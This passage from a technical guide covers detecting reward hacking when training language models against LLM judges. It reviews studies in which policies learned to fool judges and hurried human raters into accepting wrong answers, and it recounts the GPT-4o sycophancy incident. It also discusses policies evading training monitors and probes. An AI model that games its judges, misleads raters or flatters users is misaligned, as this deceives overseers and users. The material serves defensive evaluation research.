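measured signed error = J − H = (J − T) − (H − T).

Any error that the judge and the raters share cancels out. With J = 74%, H = 72% and T = 52%, the measured signed error is only two points, although the judge's win rate is 22 points too high. Agreement can stay high throughout, and prediction-powered inference would lower the win rate only to 72%. The judge gap has the same weakness. This is the most serious objection to the harness, and evidence from both judges and people supports it.

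### Errors that carry over to other judges

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on school word problems by self-play. The model wrote several answers to each problem, judged them itself without seeing the correct answer, and then trained with DPO to prefer the ones it had accepted. An answer format that discouraged reasoning kept its accuracy low. After training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 72%, but accuracy measured against the answer key stayed near 20%.

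Zhou then had other judges grade the same answers:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the run with the smallest effect on the panel. Over three runs, the panel accepted 65% of wrong answers on average after training.

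The table implies that Gemma's overall acceptance rate rose from about 81% to 93%. A harness with Gemma as its evaluation judge would have recorded a false 12-point improvement, and the judge gap would have ended near zero. Llama's false acceptances rose least, which fits Haosen Wang's finding that only some of the answers that fooled Qwen judges also fooled a Llama judge. But Llama's acceptance rate for correct answers also fell from 75% to 65%, so by the end it could barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

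Using the whole panel as the training judge made things worse. The policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and the panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%. A Qwen3-14B judge that had supplied no reward went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%.

Zhou also tested programs, though without training a policy against any judge. Three judges each read about 70 wrong programs from each of three sampling runs, and all three accepted the same 16%. If their errors had been independent, they would have all accepted about 7%. Two of the three were Qwen models, so a more varied panel might do better. However, the overlap could be larger after a policy has learned to exploit a judge.

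A judge can't overstate accuracy by more than the share of wrong answers, so it does less damage when the policy is usually right. When the same policy could reason at length, its accuracy started at 84%, and the judge overstated accuracy by only nine points after training. The objection therefore matters most for hard prompts, where the policy is wrong more often. Exploitation also isn't inevitable, since it appeared in only three of five runs with Gemma as both policy and judge.

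Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a judge that reasons before it decides is safer, using general requests that have no answer key. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, was the gold-standard judge. They used its verdicts to train smaller Qwen3 judges, some of which reasoned first, and then trained policies against those judges.

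Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually got worse by the gold-standard judge's scores, and larger judges only delayed the decline. With reasoning judges, the gold-standard scores kept rising. Ordinary agreement rates wouldn't have predicted this difference, because a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold standard slightly less than a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning one (0.86 against 0.88). Judges trained on longer reasoning produced policies with higher gold-standard scores.

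But the high scores were misleading. When the researchers read about 100 answers from one of these policies, they found that it had learned to exploit the judges instead of doing what users asked. The gold-standard judge kept rewarding such answers even after the researchers repeatedly changed its instructions. GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training, also preferred this policy's answers in about 90% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark, placing the 8-billion-parameter policy above Gemini 2.5.

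The result depended on how the judges were trained. Reasoning judges that hadn't trained on the gold-standard judge's written reasoning led to the ordinary rise and fall. One plausible explanation is that the reasoning passed on that judge's weaknesses along with its standards. A team should therefore avoid building its training judge from the evaluation judge's outputs, although GPT-4.1's verdicts show that this precaution isn't enough. Fresh human labels would probably have exposed the problem, since the researchers discovered it by reading.

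### The same judges without the rubric

Judges can also share an error because they share instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three strong models to grade policies trained on rubrics. They also asked the same models to compare a trained policy's medical answers with the starting policy's. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained policy came from the run with the stronger training judge, in which every rubric-based measure had looked good.

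On scales from 1 to 7, the rubric-free judges rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. This is probably because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. It is much easier to list what a good medical answer should mention than every way it could go wrong.

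No human experts checked which verdict was right. Length bias can't explain why the rubric-free judges preferred the shorter answers, because it would normally favor the trained policy's longer ones. These judges may have undervalued details that a doctor would want. Either way, a harness that uses a rubric should also run a rubric-free comparison every few checkpoints, and people should read the pairs on which the two verdicts conflict. With 500 prompts in both orders, the comparison costs $6 per checkpoint at the prices used earlier. It removes only errors that come from the rubric, because the judge models are the same.

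### When people approve wrong answers

The best-known evidence about human raters comes from models that are now old. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a Llama-2-7B policy answered two-option questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. In the second, a policy based on Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs.

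The researchers trained both policies with PPO. For the questions, the reward came from a model trained either on verdicts about similar arguments or on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two easiest tests. The researchers chose this rule because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

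Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering judged answers to 250 questions per task. They didn't know whether the model had given an answer before or after training. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and the students could run the code.

| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Human error rate | Wrong answers that people accepted |
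|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. True accuracy barely changed in any of the three settings, so fresh labels from these raters would have shown an improvement that hadn't happened. Time pressure probably contributed. A 5,000-token passage takes perhaps 15 minutes to read, so many raters must have relied on the policy's argument.

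Later work casts doubt on the training setup. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the study's code that neither reward model was given the passage. The policy was given only the beginning, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of these excerpts didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't assess whether its answers were correct.

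Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They completed only one corrected run and didn't retrain the programming policy or repeat the human study. They also report the original team's defense that limited information is part of a realistic setup for human evaluation.

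The human results still show that hurried raters can miss errors that a poorly informed reward encourages. They are weak evidence of how often this happens when the reward model and the policy have the information they need. A team can avoid the same flaw by checking before the run that the policy and the judge both receive all the material on which the verdict depends.

A related problem occurred in a released product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and the model flattered users so much that the company began to withdraw the update within days. According to OpenAI's account of May 2, 2025, its offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small live test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and it released the update. The training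 included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thought this reward might have weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

These users may have been right about what they preferred. The measurements recorded whether people liked the answers, and people can like a flattering answer that is bad for them. Asking more raters the same question wouldn't have helped. A harness needs separate questions for faults that people may enjoy, such as whether an answer agrees with a user's mistaken claim.

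The change can also be sudden. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) gives a mathematical analysis of unstable policies, motivated partly by OpenAI's reports of sycophancy. If a reward rates several kinds of answer almost equally, a tiny change in the reward can move the best policy from one kind to another. Human labels collected before a reward change are therefore weak evidence about the checkpoints after it.

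### Hidden answer keys

One way to address this is to include tasks with known answers among the held-out prompts. The answer key is hidden from the judges and the policy, so writing style can't influence it. For a judge that compares pairs, the useful prompts are those where exactly one of the two answers is correct. If 500 tasks with keys yield 150 such pairs and the judge picks the correct answer in 75% of them, the 95% confidence interval is about ±7 points. The team should track the judge's accuracy separately for pairs where the new answer is wrong, because exploitation would appear there first.

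Two experiments have tracked both a judge and an independent check during training. In the main run of *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, signed error stayed near −5 points, and accuracy on 500 held-out mathematics problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Accuracy reached 76.9% with the answer key as the reward, but only 72.8% with random rewards.

The researchers also trained on 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed. On these, the same judge with the same calibration gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, while true accuracy was 17%, a signed error of about +11 points. The judge accepted 9% to 10% of wrong answers throughout this run, so the error seems to have come from the harder problems rather than growing exploitation. Checking a judge against an answer key for easy tasks can therefore make it look safe when it is overconfident on hard ones. The study came from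 the company that built the judge and used one small policy, with one run per setting.

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, studied agents that operate a computer. During training, every attempt received a verdict from the reward model and another from fixed rules that inspect the result. The table shows changes over 75 training steps with a Qwen3-VL-8B policy, averaged over three kinds of application:

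| Training judge | Rise in its own pass rate | Rise in the rules' pass rate | Rise that the rules don't confirm | Judge minus rules, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 points | 9.5 | 4.2 | +8.2 → +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 | 25.0 | −7.4 → +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | 5.0 | 2.9 | −16.9 → −13.9 |

CUAJudge underrated the policy at first and overrated it by the end, so its pass rate must have matched that of the rules at some point in between. A single check at that point would have made the judge look perfect. A judge can also resist exploitation but do little to improve the policy. OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed rise, but its policy succeeded on only 25.6% of test tasks, compared with 31.6% for SeekJudge's.

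SeekJudge had an advantage in this comparison because Wan and colleagues had fitted the last step of its scoring to about 1,000 attempts labeled by the same rules. The rules also make mistakes. On a separate benchmark of about 1,000 attempts, their verdicts differed from another model judge's 71 times, and a person who didn't know which verdict was which agreed with the model judge in 48 of those cases. Errors on that scale could account for much of SeekJudge's 4.2 points, but not for CUAJudge's 25.

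Answer keys leave most of an assistant's work unchecked. For example, a mathematics key can't measure tone, judgment or the quality of medical advice. A policy may also learn to exploit the judge on essays but not on problems with short, definite answers. Good results on prompts with answer keys are therefore weak evidence about open-ended prompts. But if the judge fails even on prompts with keys, where its task is clearest, that is a strong warning.

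### More time and different evidence

Giving raters more time addresses the conditions in Wen and colleagues' study. The correct answers to their reading questions came from three to five people without a time limit, and the full test suites for the programs averaged 34 tests. A harness can copy this on a small scale by having experts rejudge 50 of the 200 pairs at each labeled checkpoint, with no time limit, access to sources and a way to run code. If the ordinary raters favor the new answer more often than the experts do, and the difference grows during the run, the ordinary raters are being misled too.

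With 50 pairs, only a large difference will be visible. If the two groups disagree on 20% of the pairs, the interval for the difference in win rate is about ±12 points. Expert verdicts can also be expensive. At *GDPval*'s $86 per assessment, 50 of them cost $4,300. Experts also make mistakes. When an independent expert judged the 278 difficult attempts in Wan and colleagues' benchmark once, without seeing the labels, the verdicts matched the carefully reviewed labels only 81% of the time. For very long or specialized work, the policy may make errors that no available expert would find.

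A judge can also use evidence that the policy doesn't control. For example, running a program is better than just reading it. When the judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* was more than 90% confident that a program was correct, it was right only 74% of the time, because it couldn't see how the code would behave on unusual inputs. A judge of factual answers can look up the sources itself instead of relying on the answer's quotations.

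When a problem has a definite answer, the judge can solve it before grading. In Zhou's experiment, a judge told to recompute the result still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. Requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing reduced this to 1%, even though it could see the policy's answer from the start. When Zhou trained the policy with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs.

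The method works only if the judge can solve the problem. On programming tasks, Zhou had judges choose the best of 16 candidate programs. Solving first reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's overstatement of quality from 38 to 23 points, but a 1.7-billion-parameter judge did slightly worse because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that code can match exactly, so it doesn't apply to summaries or advice. For those tasks, a team can have the judge list the facts an answer must get right before reading either response, but Zhou leaves open-ended answers to future work.

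## What to do when the alarm fires

The right response to an alarm depends on its cause, and a rollback would waste days of good training if the only problem is an updated judge. The team should therefore leave the training setup alone until it has worked through these steps:

1. **Pause or branch the run.** Save the weights and the optimizer state. If the GPUs have other work, pause. Otherwise let a copy continue, knowing that the team may discard it.
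2. **Rescore saved answers with the frozen judge.** For the 400 labeled pairs from steps 100 and 500, in both orders, this takes 800 calls, or $4.80 at the prices used earlier.
3. **Read the answers.** Start where the training judge most strongly prefers the new answer and the evaluation judge prefers the reference response. Then read pairs where both judges prefer the new answer and people don't, because comparing the judges can't reveal an error they share.
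4. **Label a fresh batch.** Use about 200 prompts that played no part in the alarm. Alarms tend to fire when chance errors make things look worse, so the figures that triggered one often exaggerate the problem.
5. **Decide**, using the rule written before the run.

The anchor verdicts and fresh labels together point to one of four main causes:

| Cause | Response | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Changed judge | Rescore all saved answers with one version and keep training | $180 for 30 checkpoints |
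| Exploited training judge | Return to an earlier checkpoint and repair the reward before continuing | Lost training steps and new labels |
| Harder pairs | Keep training, and have experts or more raters judge each pair | More expensive labels |
| Changed raters | Have the same people label both checkpoints together before deciding | 400 labels |

If the evaluation judge has also begun to overrate the policy, as in the step-500 example, the team needs a new judge. The team can use half of the existing human labels to choose among candidates and the other half to check the one it chose.

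### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

A rollback limits the damage quickly. OpenAI took about 24 hours to fully roll back the GPT-4o update that flattered users, according to its post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Changes to the system prompt the night before the rollback began had already reduced much of the effect. OpenAI afterwards committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when the metrics look good.

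A rollback doesn't repair the reward, so the policy may learn the same exploit again. Repairing the reward but continuing from the damaged policy is also risky. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds. Before each round, they used a larger reward model in place of people to label pairs of the policy's current answers, then trained a new small reward model on those labels.

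Restarting every round from the original policy worked best. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Blending the weights of the old and new policies helped on average but didn't rescue the worst runs. Wolf and colleagues didn't test a restart from a checkpoint saved before the decline. Such a restart would keep more progress, but the policy at that checkpoint may already have begun to learn the exploit.

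### Retraining the training judge

The same experiment supports retraining the reward model on fresh labels. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts, and training on all the comparisons so far worked better than training on only the newest ones or a fixed-size sample. In the first round, the gold score turned negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round it stayed positive, although some overoptimization remained. The gains from additional rounds mostly faded after the third.

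A thousand comparisons per round is five times the harness's usual batch of 200, and the team can't reuse them to validate the retrained judge. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* avoids new labels by giving more weight to old comparisons whose answers resemble the current policy's. For two answers y₁ and y₂, the weight is

w = [π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] · [π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)].

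If one answer is now three times as likely as it was under the starting policy and the other is half as likely, the weight is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. These ratios vary enormously for long answers, so the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which turns even a ratio of e¹⁰⁰ into about 1.1.

In comparisons of forum-post summaries judged by a gold reward model, a 1-billion-parameter policy won 73.6% with this method and 62.9% with ordinary PPO. Much of the gain may come from another change, measuring the KL penalty from the most recent policy instead of the starting one. In a comparison with one run per setting, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

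The method needs the probability of every old answer under the model that wrote it, so it can't use comparisons from unknown models. Reweighting also can't help with an exploit that never appears in the old answers, so the team needs fresh labels for that. When a team using PPO changes the reward model, it should also reset the value model and the optimizer state, as the researchers did, because both were fitted to the old scores.

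### Dropping rubric criteria at random

When the reward comes from a rubric, *Rubric Dropout* changes it without new labels or extra judge calls. At each training step, it removes a random share of every rubric's criteria but keeps at least three. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns reward only in the steps that keep that criterion.

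The table shows the change in the stronger judge's score, in points, averaged over steps 400 to 600:

| Policy size | Medicine, 30% dropped | Medicine, 50% dropped | Science, 30% dropped | Science, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | +1.0 | +2.0 | +6.4 | +7.0 |
| 4 billion | +0.7 | +3.0 | +5.3 | +2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | +1.7 | 0.0 | +2.4 | +3.4 |

Most of this gain comes from a slower decline late in training. The best medical scores of the 8-billion-parameter policies were 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with half the criteria dropped, so a team that stops training at the peak gains little from dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

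All of these figures come from single runs except the one for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half the criteria dropped, which the researchers trained twice. One run scored 26.2%, which gives the three-point gain in the table. The other scored 23.1%, about the same as without dropout. The larger science gains are more convincing, but they also need repeating.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria reward the same habit, dropping each with a probability of 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a whole. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the reported comparisons, although the 2.8-point gain relies on the weaker of those two repeated runs.

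### Penalizing or dropping flagged samples

A team can also add a monitor that looks for reward hacking during training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B on coding, medical chat and short biographies. Each task's reward had a loophole that the policy found on its own. The monitor was either a language model or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the policy's activations.

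Simply penalizing flagged answers didn't work well, and the policy still exploited the loophole in most of the coding runs. A monitor's accuracy measured before training was a poor guide to its success. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. The simulated monitors' errors were random, so they had no pattern for a policy to exploit.

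The rewards help to explain when exploitation pays. A program that passed the tests earned 3.5 points, one that merely compiled earned 0.5, and a flag cost 3. With a 90% accurate monitor, exploiting the loophole earned

0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8 points on average.

An honest attempt with a 35% chance of success earned 1.55 points, or 1.25 after false alarms. By the same arithmetic, a policy that solved only 20% of the problems would earn 0.8 points either way. Easier problems should therefore reduce exploitation of the loophole, and they did. Without a monitor, all runs on the hard problems exploited it, compared with 60% of those on the easiest set.

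Dropping flagged answers from training gives the policy less information about the monitor than penalizing them does. When the monitor was a probe, dropping them prevented the policy from learning to shift its activations to avoid detection, but the policy could still exploit errors the probe had from the start. When the monitor was a language model, dropping them brought no benefit. Heavier penalties suppressed more exploitation, but with the heaviest graded penalty, 40% of runs degenerated into wrong answers.

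In the biography task, a stronger language model, a lower threshold for flagging and easier prompts together reduced exploitation by 86 percentage points compared with no monitor. An improved probe reduced it by only 9 points. These results come from one small policy and loopholes the researchers already knew about. A team responding to an alarm may not know what to monitor.

A monitor that changes the reward is part of the training judge. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, judges not used in training also lost accuracy on the policy's answers. After adding a monitor, the team should recheck its evaluation judge against fresh human labels.

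### Why the evaluation judge must stay out of the reward

If the evaluation judge is better than the training judge, it is tempting to use it as the reward. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains the danger with a small calculation. Suppose 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If a team tries methods at random and tests each model only after training, the share of passing models that are aligned is

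(0.1 × 0.9)/(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

According to the post, if the test is easy to circumvent, the main effect of adding it to the training objective would probably be to turn detectable failures into undetectable ones. The share of aligned models would then stay near 10%.

The post concedes that a weak test helps little even when the team keeps it out of training. If only 1% of methods work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, only about 2% of passing models are aligned. A response, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that training objectives already contain many imperfect measures of alignment, and that some measures are better used in training while others are better held in reserve. A team can reasonably start training on a good evaluation judge if it has first validated an independent replacement.

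Choosing a checkpoint by the evaluation judge's score also optimizes against that judge, though far less than training does. Choosing one of 20 checkpoints transfers at most log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, of information from the judge's scores. Choosing by the training judge's score is worse, because in a run that exploited that judge, it would tend to pick one of the most affected checkpoints. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, picks the checkpoint with the highest training-judge score on held-out data and then tests it on separate benchmarks.

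### The best of 20 checkpoints

Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and the score of each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of 20 independent standard normal values averages 1.87, so the best score will be

1.87 × 2 = 3.7 points too high on average.

An error of two points is realistic when all checkpoints are scored on the same 300 prompts. The standard error of one win rate near 50% is 2.9 points, but if the correlation between checkpoints is 0.5, they share half of the variance. The shared half moves every score together and doesn't affect which checkpoint is chosen, so the remaining error is 2.9 × √0.5 = 2.0 points.

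If the checkpoints do differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case. With a true spread of s and an independent error of e,

average overstatement = κ · e²/√(s² + e²),

where κ is 1.87 for 20 candidates. If s and e are both 2 points, the overstatement falls to 2.6 points. Neighboring checkpoints often resemble each other, so 20 of them may behave like a smaller number of independent candidates.

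The effect can be much larger with small samples and repeated selection. Hu and Tang had models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep the versions that scored better. When the models selected on 16 items, the final score overstated accuracy on new items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the overstatement was 1 to 5 points. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, reports that the ranking from a 36-sample evaluation changed when the sample grew to 500.

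The sealed prompt set corrects for lucky prompts if the team chooses one checkpoint before scoring it on that set. If the team scores three equally good finalists on the sealed set and picks the highest scorer, the winning score is again about 1.7 points too high. A small untouched sample can remove the average bias but still give an imprecise result. In Hu and Tang's experiments, estimates from 64 new items were typically off by about 6 points.

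New prompts don't remove the judge's errors. Suppose the judge overrates some of the 20 equally good checkpoints more than others, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Combined with the 2-point error from the prompts, this gives a total standard deviation of √(2² + 3²) = 3.6 points, and the best score is 6.7 points too high on average. About two of those points come from the chance selection of prompts. The rest would remain on the sealed set, because the judge would overrate the same style there. Fresh human labels on the chosen checkpoint's answers to the sealed prompts correct for both the prompt error and the judge's error, except for errors that the raters share with the judge.

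Later comparisons with the chosen checkpoint are biased in the opposite direction. If the team compares one retrained policy with it on the original prompts, the old checkpoint's lucky score makes the new policy look worse by comparison. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) shows that reusing the prompts in this way makes the team less likely to switch to a policy that is no better. But the team may also miss a small real improvement.

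### A decision record

The record should include any exceptions to the plan. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, gives a good example. The developers fixed their selection rule before the pilot runs, but no checkpoint passed. They waived one failed item, in which the model accepted a user's false claim about its identity, and reported it as a failure of the released model. They also froze the chosen checkpoint before generating any answers to the sealed prompts.

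Here is a completed record for the step-500 example, with invented follow-up results:

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Alarm | Since step 100, agreement fell from 78% to 66% (z = 2.7) and signed error grew from 2 to 22 points (z = 4.0) |
| Run | Paused at step 520, with weights and optimizer state saved |
| Judge check | Rescoring 400 labeled pairs changed 6 verdicts, 3 in each direction; no sign of a changed judge |
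| Rater check | Judge matched new labels on 38 of 50 old pairs (76%); two raters agreed on 80% of pairs at both steps |
| Reading | Of the 56 pairs where only the evaluation judge preferred the new answer to people's choice, 39 contained confident but unsupported details; the training judge also preferred the new answer in 51 |
| Fresh batch | 200 other prompts: judge's win rate 72%, human win rate 51%, agreement 67%, signed error 21 points |
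| Likely cause | The policy is exploiting errors that both judges share |
| Earlier checkpoint | Step 300, 200 labels: judge's win rate 64%, human win rate 59%, agreement 77%, signed error 5 points |
| Decision | Reject step 500, return to step 300, and retrain the training judge on the old comparisons plus 1,000 new ones |
| Evaluation judge | Replace it with a model from another family, after testing on labels not used to choose it |
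| Cost | 220 training steps, 450 labels for diagnosis and 1,000 for retraining |
| Remaining doubt | Step 300's lead over step 500 in human win rate is 7.5 ± 8.4 points, using both batches from step 500 |
| Next check | Label 200 pairs 100 steps after restarting; if signed error exceeds 10 points, restart from the original policy |
| Sealed set | Unopened; reserved for the release decision |
| Exceptions to the plan | None |
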